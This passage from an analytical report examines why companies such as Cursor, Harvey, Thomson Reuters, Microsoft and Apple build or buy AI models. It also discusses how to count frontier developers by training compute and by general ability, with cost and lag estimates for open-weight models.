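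European law would have given Cursor little help. Constantin notes that the European Union's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers only when they choose to leave, not when the provider ends the service.

### Why suppliers ban training on their outputs

The terms that xAI violated are common. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms include a similar ban. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms are similar. Without such a ban, a customer could pay for a few million answers, train a cheaper model on them and stop buying. The supplier would have paid to develop the more capable model and then lost the customer.

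Suppliers sometimes sell permission to distil their models, as Google reportedly did to Apple with Gemini, but most customers cannot get such a licence. If they want to build, they have to use open weights, as Cursor did with Kimi, or train from scratch, as Microsoft did. The bans affect which option a company chooses and make strong open-weight models more valuable to anyone who wants to leave a supplier.

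They are also hard to enforce. A model's output is ordinary text or code, and a coding tool like Cursor handles enormous amounts of it every day. Its users accept, reject or edit what a model writes and combine it with their own work. Training on those decisions may teach a new model a good deal about the old one, even if nobody set out to copy it. Cursor has not disclosed which model generated the synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so outsiders cannot tell whether a supplier could have objected.

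OpenAI could therefore believe that Cursor had kept to its contract and still see more risk after the sale. Cursor's team now worked for the same unit that trained Grok, and OpenAI might never find out if outputs passed from one group to the other.

### What happened on 12 November

When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. Ehsan wrote that the extension was reportedly temporary and had no end date. On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", which could have made it look even more like a competitor's product, but two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the whole GPT-6 family would be available in Grok Build, and that OpenAI would offer Astra to more developers and businesses.

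In return, OpenAI got stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams had made this possible, but didn't explain what they had built. One plausible measure would be a system that keeps OpenAI's outputs away from the people who train Grok.

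### Hold-up or enforcement

The events fit the definition of hold-up in several ways. Cursor had spent nearly four years fitting its product to OpenAI's models, among others. After that investment, OpenAI threatened to withdraw, refused to supply its next model and obtained better terms. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since developers who could no longer use its models in Cursor might have moved to Codex. On this reading, Cursor's experience shows that building a product on a competitor's model is dangerous.

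But a supplier can hold up only a customer that depends on it, and Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI, whose models reportedly handled only about 5% of its traffic. Cursor earned $608 million between the day the sale closed and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. If revenue was proportional to traffic and every customer who used OpenAI's models had left, Cursor would have lost around $230 million a year. The actual loss would probably have been much smaller, because the editor also offered Composer, Grok and models from Anthropic and Google. Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI's standard prices.

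Traffic may understate the harm, because some customers rarely use the best model but want it for their hardest problems, and they might leave an editor that lacks it. For them, losing Astra would have mattered more than losing the older models. The loss of Astra was also the part of OpenAI's decision that took effect at once, and it is the most likely source of any damage Cursor suffered before December.

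OpenAI's conduct over time also favours the second reading, that it was enforcing its terms against a rival. It kept supplying Cursor after it had its own coding agent, and after Cursor released Composer 2. It gave notice only when a competing laboratory that had broken OpenAI's terms became Cursor's owner. Hold-up usually exploits something that a contract leaves open, but the parties had already agreed in writing what would happen if Cursor's ownership changed. OpenAI then settled for protections on outputs, which fits its stated complaint. It has not said whether prices also changed, and a large price rise would be evidence for the first reading.

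I find the enforcement reading more convincing, but it should not reassure other buyers much. A customer that gets 80% of its traffic from one supplier would suffer badly from the same notice, however good the supplier's reasons were. Cursor may have been safe partly because it had built Composer. Without a cheap model of its own, it would probably have sent more requests to OpenAI, making the threat more serious. Building had already lowered L, the loss if supply ended, in the inequality from the first section.

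The probability of that loss, q, depended largely on a decision by Cursor's owners. Windsurf and Cursor both ran into trouble when a rival laboratory bought them or was about to. A startup that sells several developers' models risks losing some of them if it sells itself to one of those developers. The loss is far from certain, since Cursor continued to offer Anthropic's models under SpaceX, even though Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over a purchase that never happened.

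Fear of being cut off also doesn't explain well why Cursor built Composer. The Windsurf episode may have encouraged Cursor to build, but Cursor released Composer 2 five months before OpenAI's notice, and the lower cost per task was reason enough. The threatened cut-off resulted from the sale to SpaceX, which Cursor pursued at least partly to get chips for larger models.

### No additional developer

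Before the sale, Cursor was not a frontier-capable developer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model specialised entirely in coding. Cursor did better on the test of independence, but like other companies that built on Kimi, it could pass only while another laboratory also published a strong base model.

Cursor might have become an independent frontier developer if its models trained from scratch had succeeded. The sale ended that possibility by moving its researchers into SpaceX's AI unit. That unit already trained Grok, so the purchase did not add a frontier developer either. It is hard to say how likely Cursor was to become one on its own, since it relied on SpaceX's chips even before the sale.

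Musk's admission also raises a question about SpaceX's own place on the list. If much of Grok's ability comes from OpenAI's outputs, SpaceX is less independent than its chips and staff suggest. The admission establishes that xAI distilled from OpenAI, but not how much Grok gained. The agreement of 2 December may provide some evidence. If its protections work and new versions of Grok still keep pace with the best models, SpaceX can probably manage without OpenAI's outputs.

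## Harvey and Thomson Reuters: building on open-weight models

Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell legal software, released their own models in August 2026. Both started from Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor had with Composer. Harvey, a startup launched in 2022, was paying so much for other companies' models that it lost money on its sales. Thomson Reuters, which also sells tax software and owns the Reuters news agency, had worked on its model for about two years and still sends most of its AI work to outside suppliers.

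### Harvey's margin

Harvey previously owned a legal model. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat that model on Harvey's own test. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that Harvey then planned to fine-tune several suppliers' models instead of building its own.

Buying models became expensive for Harvey in 2026. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, which means it went from spending about 50 cents to serve each dollar of sales to spending $1.50. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) takes the margin figures from Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed source. Customers had begun to use Harvey's AI agents much more after an update in March, and Harvey said its token use rose twentyfold during the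 year. At sales of $350 million a year, roughly Harvey's level in August, a margin of minus 50% would mean a loss of $175 million a year before research and marketing costs.

Harvey's margin turned positive after it introduced its new model, Tenet, on 20 August. But Bloomberg's sources said Harvey had also changed how it uses AI in other ways. Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it still had to bring this work into production, so Tenet may have handled too little customer work to explain much of the recovery. Cheaper suppliers may also have helped. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were lowering business customers' costs in September.

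The losses were not Harvey's original reason to build, either. In August, the company said it had been working on open-weight models for six months, so it started around February, before the update that drove up usage.

### What Tenet added to its base

Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. Harvey trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated assignments. Each included a short request, written as if by a law firm partner, and a folder of client documents. Another language model graded the resulting memo or contract against an expert's checklist of about 50 items. The reward depended on the share of items satisfied and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result. Harvey used no customer data. It hired lawyers to invent the disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work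 is here*.

Harvey trained Tenet from Kimi K3 using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional weights. Tenet therefore falls between light fine-tuning and full post-training on the ladder in the first section.

Fireworks AI, which supplied the training system, reports that Tenet satisfied every checklist item on 19.7% of test tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Unmodified Kimi K3 did so on 10.8%. Tenet cost $5.92 per task and Kimi K3 $5.62, or about $30 and $52 respectively for each task completed perfectly.

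Tenet costs slightly more to run per task than the model Harvey started with. Training improved the quality of its work, but its low price comes from the open weights, so a company that only wants to cut costs can use an open-weight model without training it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that AT&T cut its AI costs by 56% by moving work to open models, with a 2% loss in quality, and that Pinterest now spends $8 on work that used to cost $100.

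The size of Tenet's improvement is uncertain. Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on APEX Agents, a test of corporate legal work that Harvey had not trained for. But Harvey tested Tenet in its own software, where unmodified Kimi K3 scored 67.5%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the software around the model. Results on the Legal Agent Benchmark also depend on the set-up. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the testing company Artificial Analysis used different software and measured 26.7% for unmodified Kimi K3, which is higher than Harvey's own result for Tenet.

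### How Thomson Reuters made its model

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that differs more from its base. The team started with Qwen3.5-397B, an already post-trained open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first edited it so that its answers on politically contested topics followed a publicly written set of principles. The final version of this edit took only about 210 chip-hours.

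The next step was continued pretraining. The team and DatologyAI, a data company, selected and produced a mixture of 200 billion tokens from a collection of more than 19 trillion. About a third was Thomson Reuters' own material, such as case law, regulations, contracts and decades of news. Another third was synthetic text based on those documents, and the rest was general text meant to preserve the model's existing skills.

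Continued pretraining taught the model law but damaged other abilities. The researchers tried gentler training, which did less damage but also taught it less. After post-training, these versions were no better than a model that had skipped continued pretraining. The researchers succeeded by training intensively and then merging the result with the earlier model, taking a weighted average of their weights. They then trained the merged model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which included research tasks that used Thomson Reuters' databases.

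The table gives percentage scores from the company's own tests.

| Tests | Thomson | Qwen3.5-397B (its base) | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 78.4 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax average | 85.1 | 81.9 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| General average | 76.7 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Coding only | 39.9 | 43.9 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| Overall average | 78.5 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 |

Chen and colleagues present Thomson as a frontier model, but its overall average makes it look stronger than it is. Thirteen of the 24 tests in that average cover law, tax or journalism. More than a third of the gain over Qwen comes from a single test of political neutrality, on which Thomson scored 97.3 and Kimi K3 33.5. Without that test, Thomson averages 77.7 and Kimi K3 77.6. Kimi K3, which anyone could download in July, therefore did about as well on the rest of the company's own tests as the model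 the company published in August. Thomson is clearly better than its base model in law, but well below the frontier in coding.

### Why a $450,000 run belongs to a $40 million project

Chen and colleagues put the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, experiments, and payments to experts and outside companies. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of that total.

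Much of the other 99% went on finding out what to run. Nobody could have known in advance that harsh training followed by merging would beat gentle training, so the team tested many combinations of training intensity and merging ratio. It also built systems to train and serve the model, and tests to detect when improving the model at law had made it worse at something else. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) lists further advantages that a newcomer could not quickly copy. Thomson Reuters had about 30 scientists and engineers, some from a startup it had bought, more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and several trillion tokens of content. The $40 million does not include the cost of creating that content.

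The gap also shows that the company is only loosely tied to Alibaba. Only the final run and some of the tuning before it are specific to Qwen. The archive, the expert-written tests and most of the software would work with another base model. Switching to one would probably cost much closer to $450,000 than to $40 million, although the team would have to repeat some experiments. The same reasoning applies to Harvey, which trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. At the hourly price implied by Thomson Reuters' figures, that training would cost a little over $1 million.

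The expensive assets are specific to law and to the company's products. A chipmaker would pay little for a checklist that grades merger agreements, but a legal software company can use it to train and judge every model it adopts. If the company uses such assets to fine-tune a closed model, they become tied to that model's supplier, because the company cannot take the weights elsewhere. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most, which here is the legal company.

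Thomson Reuters inherited most of these assets, while Harvey had to buy or build them. Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning* reports that Harvey published its benchmark even though the AI laboratories could use it to improve their own models. Kimi K3's predecessor, K2.6, had scored 0% on Artificial Analysis's version of that benchmark, so general models can improve at such work very quickly. A good test may remain useful for choosing between models after it has stopped giving its owner a better model than competitors have.

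### Price or fear of the supplier

In the inequality from the first section, Harvey's rising token use greatly increased the saving from building. SiliconANGLE's coverage of Tenet similarly notes that companies usually spend much more on running models than on training them. With usage that high, Harvey had reason to stop buying even from a supplier it trusted completely.

Price explains Thomson Reuters' decision less well. Its model, Thomson, handles only 5 to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's main AI product. Thomson mostly reviews large collections of documents. Spread over two years, the project cost $20 million a year. Even if Thomson cost nothing to run and replaced 10% of CoCounsel's spending on models, that spending would have to be $200 million a year for the savings to cover the project. The company has not published how much it spends on models, and Thomson's share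 of the work may grow. But the project also began well before Harvey's costs jumped.

Chen and colleagues give independence as the main reason. They want an organisation to control its model's values, its data and the timing of updates, which the supplier of a closed model would otherwise decide. This is similar to the concern about hold-up, but it does not show that Thomson Reuters feared being cut off by a supplier. CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so losing one would be manageable. The company may have cared more about training on its archive without handing it to a possible competitor. According to Lorica, it had also tried light fine-tuning first, but improving the model at one task made it worse at others.

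Both companies have suppliers that compete with them. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said "our main competitor is the labs", according to Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*. OpenAI owns part of Harvey and was reportedly preparing a legal product. Harvey's customers also have a reason to avoid relying on one supplier. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra pointed out that a law firm that used only Anthropic's models would have trouble representing OpenAI.

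Supply can also fail without opportunism by the supplier. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers had built applications on Anthropic's Fable 5, which was withdrawn shortly after its release. She links the growing interest in open models to changes in US policy and rising costs. Downloaded weights protect a company from interruptions in supply, whether or not the supplier is acting opportunistically.

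A large enough price cut by OpenAI and Anthropic would help show why a company built its own model, because a company that did so to save money should go back to buying, while one that wanted control should not. Harvey might well abandon its model again, as it did with an earlier one once better models were for sale.

### Buying a half-made model

A company can now buy most of the steps in making a model. Harvey obtained training systems and research help from Fireworks AI, Baseten, Applied Compute and Engram, and expert data from Mercor and others. Thomson Reuters, which has a larger in-house team, bought help with data from DatologyAI. These suppliers let a company divide up the work of making a specialised model, much as car makers could divide up the work of making a car.

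Amazon sells unfinished models through its Nova Forge service, which provides checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and the computers and software to continue training them. Lorica links to a CNBC report that puts the price at $100,000 a year. Reddit used the service to build a moderation model that it says misses fewer threats and replaces several earlier models. Amazon supplied nearly everything except the knowledge of how Reddit's communities behave, which came from Reddit.

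Nova Forge resembles the hybrid arrangements described earlier. The customer decides what the model learns but can get the next checkpoint only if Amazon chooses to sell it. If the finished model can run only on Amazon's computers, the customer also depends on Amazon to keep using it, however much of its own data went into the training. A company that builds on open weights has more freedom but has to do more of the work itself.

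Companies with unusual knowledge have the most to gain from either route. C3 AI, a business software company, uses a programming system that rarely appears in public data. Models that looked up the system's documentation passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. With agents and tools, frontier models passed about 60% but took around two minutes to answer. C3 AI trained its own model because buying a better general one had not solved the problem.

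### What a specialist firm should keep

Owning a model may matter less to a specialist firm than owning what surrounds it. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) examine the advice that companies selling AI for one profession, such as law or accounting, should go "headless". A headless company gives up its own interface and lets general agents, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic, call on its expertise as a service. This way it reaches more users and has no interface to build.

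Hydari and Muzaffar agree that the interface can often move to another firm, but argue that responsibility for the result often should not. A client who buys an audit is paying partly for a named accountant's signature and for records that would stand up in court. These assets and the AI complement each other, because the AI speeds up the work of an accountant, who in turn makes its output acceptable. An agent's owner can copy a specialist's features, send users to a competitor or learn from users' questions, but it cannot easily reproduce years of evidence and regulated procedures.

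The right boundary therefore differs from task to task. The results of citation checks and document comparisons are easy to verify, so a legal company can offer these services as components inside someone else's agent. A brief filed in court needs a responsible lawyer and a record of how the lawyer reached its conclusions. A company that does both kinds of work should run them as separate businesses, because the components compete on price and speed, while the court work competes on trust.

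By this reasoning, Thomson's main task, reviewing large sets of contracts, is closer to a component, and general models may soon do it just as well. Thomson Reuters' databases are harder to replace. In a blind comparison covering more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson with access to those databases over OpenAI and Anthropic models with web access. The preference was clear on legal questions, but results were mixed on general ones. The company ran the study itself and gave its model the better sources, so the result is stronger evidence of the databases' value than of the model's.

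The argument has a gap when applied to law, because the lawyer who signs a brief usually works for the law firm, not for Harvey or Thomson Reuters. Neither seller therefore owns the most important asset on Hydari and Muzaffar's list. Their paper also offers examples rather than measurements. They accept that a firm can profit from a model if competitors cannot copy its training data or tests, which fits Thomson Reuters better than Harvey.

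### What both companies still need from others

Harvey and Thomson Reuters need new open-weight models to keep up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap reopens with each new generation. Many of the most popular open models come from China, as The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026) notes, so the Chinese or US government could cut off the supply. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer but decided against it.

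The choice of base models is widening, however. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an American model with 816 billion parameters, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Harvey has also trained versions of GLM-5.2 and Qwen for narrower tasks, so it has some practice in switching base models.

A licence can restrict a company even after it has downloaded the weights. Moonshot allows others to build on Kimi K3, but companies that sell access to models as a service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. Harvey has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). If the clause covers a seller of legal software, Moonshot could demand a high price after Harvey has trained its model, which would be a hold-up. But Harvey could retrain on another base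 model for perhaps a few million dollars, which limits how much Moonshot could charge.

Both companies still buy closed models for the hardest work. According to Constantin, Anthropic said on a slide at an investor event that Harvey needs its Opus model for the most difficult tasks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Harvey does route work among several suppliers. CoCounsel sends at least 90% of its work to models other than Thomson.

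Chen and colleagues argue that Thomson Reuters can train its next model from Thomson instead of from a new Qwen, and that after a few generations the original base will hardly matter. They also believe that more large-scale pretraining no longer brings large improvements. Microsoft apparently disagrees, since it went on to train MAI-Base-2. C3 AI has been through five generations of its model and has repeated the process as stronger open models appeared, which also counts against the argument. Since unmodified Kimi K3 already matches Thomson on most of the company's own tests, Thomson Reuters may find a new base more attractive than its own last model.

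### More models, but no new frontier developer

Many companies can now afford to make a model. Abridge, which makes software for doctors, is building on Nvidia's open weights, and Decagon, a customer service company, sends 80% of queries to its own models. A firm with good data, a few dozen specialists and tens of millions of dollars can do what Thomson Reuters did, and a firm that outsources more of the work may need less.

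Neither Harvey nor Thomson Reuters adds to the number of frontier-capable developers. Harvey has shown only that Tenet is good at legal work, and Thomson is too weak at coding to be close to the best in general ability. Both companies, like Cursor before its sale, still rely on other laboratories to publish strong base models.

Thomson Reuters could change this assessment by building several generations of models from its own weights, without using new open-weight releases, and staying within a stated number of months of the best models on general tests, including coding. That would support its claim that pretraining matters less than it used to, and many more companies could then become independent frontier developers. Otherwise, a company in this position would have to train a competitive base model from scratch to become one.

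## How these choices change the number of developers

All five companies changed where their AI models come from, but only Microsoft may have become a new frontier developer by doing so.

### The five companies compared

| Company | What it bought | What it made | Motive the evidence best supports | Dependence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Small models for frequent tasks; large base models trained from scratch | Lower cost for the small models, bargaining power and insurance for the large ones | Could train again without any supplier, but still buys for Copilot |
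| Apple | Gemini, with a reported right to distil it | Five models developed with Google | A better model than its own | Needs Google or another willing teacher for the next generation |
| Cursor | API access, then the open weights of Kimi K2.5 | Composer, a coding model | Lower cost per task | Now part of SpaceX, which trains its own models |
| Harvey | API access, then the open weights of Kimi K3 | Tenet, a legal model | Lower cost, though work began before its bills jumped | Needs new open weights, and closed models for hard tasks |
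| Thomson Reuters | API access, then the open weights of Qwen3.5 | Thomson, a model for law, tax and news | Control over data, values and updates | Probably needs new open weights; buys at least 90% of CoCounsel's AI work |

All five companies kept buying, and they mostly made the part that few others could make well. Microsoft can watch people use Excel, Cursor can recreate sessions in its own editor, and Thomson Reuters has a huge legal archive. Four of the five got the general part, a capable base or teacher model, from another developer. This division fits Williamson's theory, under which a company should own the assets that are specific to it and buy whatever a supplier can produce more cheaply for everybody.

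The theory does worse at predicting who will build a large general model. It predicts that customers will build the most when they depend heavily on a supplier they cannot trust. But Microsoft built the most, even though it could switch among suppliers and had just secured its OpenAI licence through 2032. Apple put its main phone rival's technology into its most important product. A forecast based on dependence alone would probably have ranked those two companies in the wrong order. It would also have missed the timing at Cursor, which released Composer 2 five months before OpenAI gave notice.

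The volume of requests a company sends to models was a better guide to whether it would build or buy. Microsoft, Cursor and Harvey send so many that a small saving on each can pay for training. Frequency is one of Williamson's three attributes of transactions, but ordinary cost accounting gives the same prediction without his theory. Competence also mattered, and the theory covers it only a little. Apple had the money to build its own models and tried, but they were not good enough.

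Five cases can't show how common these changes are. Journalists covered these companies because they changed something, and companies that keep paying for API access don't get that coverage.

### Counting by computing power

By June 2025, developers had announced more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computing went into well-known models.

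Epoch AI lists 33 such models from 12 organisations. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai). The others are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the 12 have a model estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but calls the Opus figure speculative. In its wider database, Epoch uses that label for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of 30.

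Both totals are now too low. Alibaba became the thirteenth organisation in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which used an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, OpenAI would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP before the end of 2025.

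Microsoft belongs among the developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used about 6.4 million chip-hours and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3 70B. Microsoft used nearly 15 million chip-hours to train MAI-Base-2. At Meta's rate, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the actual figure is probably higher because Microsoft's chips were much faster. The total is unlikely to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, because each chip would have had to do about seven times as much computation per hour as Meta's did.

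Thomson Reuters used about one five-hundredth of the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens on a model with 17 billion active parameters, which comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Harvey used 150 chips for two months, about a thirtieth of the chip-hours used for Llama 3 70B, which was also below the threshold.

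Cursor is harder to classify. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. If that was 15% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, as Cursor's reported share implies, Cursor did the other 85% itself, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A count of developers based on all the training they do would then include Cursor, even though Moonshot trained Composer's base model. But the estimate for Kimi could be off by a factor of ten, so Cursor may have stayed below the threshold.

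### Counting by general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for general ability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a model that trails by seven points is roughly six months behind.

The highest score in late May 2026 was 159.4, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so a six-month cut-off falls at about 152.4. At least four organisations had a model above that: OpenAI, Google (156.6), Anthropic (156.2) and Meta (155.1). A nine-month cut-off, at 148.9, adds the Chinese developers Moonshot (151.6), Alibaba (150.2) and Z.ai (149.9). A one-year cut-off adds DeepSeek, with V3.2, and xAI, with Grok 4 from July 2025, bringing the total to nine.

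| What the tally counts | Cut-off | Date of data | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | June 2025 | 12, or 14 with Alibaba and Microsoft added since |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | June 2025 | 2, one of them on a speculative estimate |
| General ability | Six months behind the best public model | May 2026 | At least 4 |
| General ability | Nine months behind | May 2026 | At least 7 |
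| General ability and own base model | Six months behind | May 2026 | At least 4 |
| General ability and own base model | Nine months behind | May 2026 | At least 7 |

The scores are too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch's range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so Moonshot could be on either side of the six-month line. The group is also different on another index. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed OpenAI's best model at 60 points, Google's and Anthropic's at 57, and those of Moonshot and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi at 54.

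By December the list had changed. Moonshot's newest model was about three months behind the best closed models, so a six-month cut-off would include Moonshot along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX may also qualify, and Amazon was close to the cut-off.

Each company from the cases can now be placed.

| Company | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within six months on general ability | Also trained its own base |
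|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | In | Probably out | Out, until it releases a general model built on MAI-Base-2 | Out for now, though it does train its own base |
| Apple | Unknown | Unknown | Out, for lack of comparable scores | Out |
| Cursor (before the sale) | Perhaps in, if later training counts | Out | Out, because Composer is a coding model | Out |
| Harvey | Out | Out | Out, because it has shown only legal results | Out |
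| Thomson Reuters | Out | Out | Out, because of its coding scores | Out |

Microsoft is the most borderline case. Its best released general model, MAI-Thinking-1, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison, and Sonnet scored 152.6 on Epoch's index. MAI-Thinking-1 may therefore have been about six months behind the frontier when it came out in June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released better models since, so by December Microsoft probably no longer counted as a frontier developer. It could qualify again with MAI-Base-2.

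### Why the totals differ

The compute list includes every organisation that ever crossed a fixed compute threshold. Inflection is on it because of a 2023 model, although Microsoft hired its co-founder and several of its researchers in 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within about five months of the frontier in January 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold can therefore include developers that have fallen far behind and miss some that are close. More models also cross a fixed threshold as training runs grow, and Epoch concludes that rules based on one must either cover many models or raise the threshold over time.

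Counting capable developers gives the same totals as counting developers with their own base models, because no company in these data had come within nine months of the frontier in general ability by adapting somebody else's weights. Harvey altered Kimi K3 only lightly to make Tenet, so Tenet may well have kept most of Kimi's general ability. If Harvey published general scores, it might immediately join the list of capable developers, and so could dozens of other companies that had downloaded Kimi K3, without any increase in the number of organisations able to build a successor to Kimi K3.

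Training a base model also doesn't prove that a developer is independent. xAI trained Grok and still distilled OpenAI's models. The last two rows of the tally are therefore an upper limit on the number of independent developers among those Epoch scored.

### Rising and falling costs

Training a leading model gets more expensive every year, which pushes companies towards buying instead of training their own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures overstate the cost of training because they include the cost of answering customers' requests, but a newcomer at the frontier has to compete with companies that can spend at this rate.

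The cost of using a model of any fixed ability has fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

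These figures measure the cost of running models, and if suppliers pass on the savings, companies have less reason to build their own. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong as saying that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Many of these users want a cheaper model and have no reason to train one.

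Training a model of a given ability has also become cheaper, though there is less evidence for this. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher on the index, less than three years later. Motif Technologies, a South Korean startup with fewer than 30 people, trained Motif 3 from scratch for about $15 million in computing, including experiments. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, called it the best open-weight model from outside China at the time.

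A short calculation shows how the two trends work together. Suppose the cost of a leading training run is multiplied by G each year, while the cost of matching any fixed ability is divided by D. A developer spends 1/R of what the leader spends. The frontier of L years ago cost G^L times less than today's, and matching it now costs D^L times less again. The developer can afford it when (GD)^L = R, so it trails the leader by

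L = ln R / ln(GD) years

If G = 4, the growth in Anthropic's spending, and D = 13, on the generous assumption that training costs fall as fast as running costs, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 14 months behind. If its budget stays the same for a year while the leader's quadruples, it falls 18 months behind. Its models keep improving and soon pass any fixed level of ability, but they are further from the frontier than before.

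To stay within six months of the leader, the developer needs about a seventh of the leader's budget, or more than a quarter if D is only 3. The formula assumes that newcomers can learn the leaders' methods, which is more likely if the methods are published. The formula still explains why the number of organisations that can match the frontier of two years ago can grow quickly while the number near today's frontier barely changes.

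### How far behind open models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones measures how much ability a company gives up by downloading a model instead of buying access to one. Estimates of this lag depend on the date and the tests used.

| Source | Date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
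| Interconnects | After Kimi K3's release in July 2026 | Perhaps 3–5 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Amazon's Ergo |

The Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the earlier gap at six to nine months and estimated that the model had roughly halved it. Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, based the December estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on scores from Artificial Analysis.

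Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions, but 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Epoch also warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. A company that builds on open weights should therefore expect a longer lag in its own work than the headline figures show.

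Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

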